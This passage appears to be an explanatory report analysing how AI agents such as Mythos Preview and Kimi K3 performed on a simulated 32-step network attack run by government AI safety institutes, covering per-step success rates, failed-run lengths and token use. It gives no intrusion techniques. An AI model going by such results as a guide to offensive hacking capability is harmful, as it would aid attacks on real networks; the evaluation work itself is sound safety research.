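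A model can also finish such a network more often without better judgement about dead ends. If every step were equally hard and a failed step ended the run, a model that succeeded at 93.1% of steps would finish all 32 about 10% of the time, and one that succeeded at 96.3% would finish about 30% of the time. An improvement of about three percentage points on ordinary steps would therefore be enough to triple the success rate. Under these assumptions, failed runs at the higher rate would average about 12 steps. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged 18, which suggests that the later steps are harder than the early ones or that the agent often recovered from its failures. Recovery is the skill relevant to dead ends, but ten runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

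TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested this open-weight model on the same network. Starting with initial access, Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts. The difference between one success in ten and three in ten is too small to rank the models clearly, because two models that each finished 20% of the time would differ by at least this much in about four comparisons out of ten. An earlier model from the same family, Kimi K2.5, stalled on much shorter machines in the trials by Lovelace and colleagues, but it ran in an older harness with a person typing the commands, so the improvement could come from the model, the harness or both.

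AISI also plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, which comes closer to measuring judgement than a count of successes does. Where the curve is flat, the agents were using tokens without advancing. To learn whether they were right to keep trying, someone would have to compare those parts of the traces with the solution, and do the same for the model with its thinking mode turned off.
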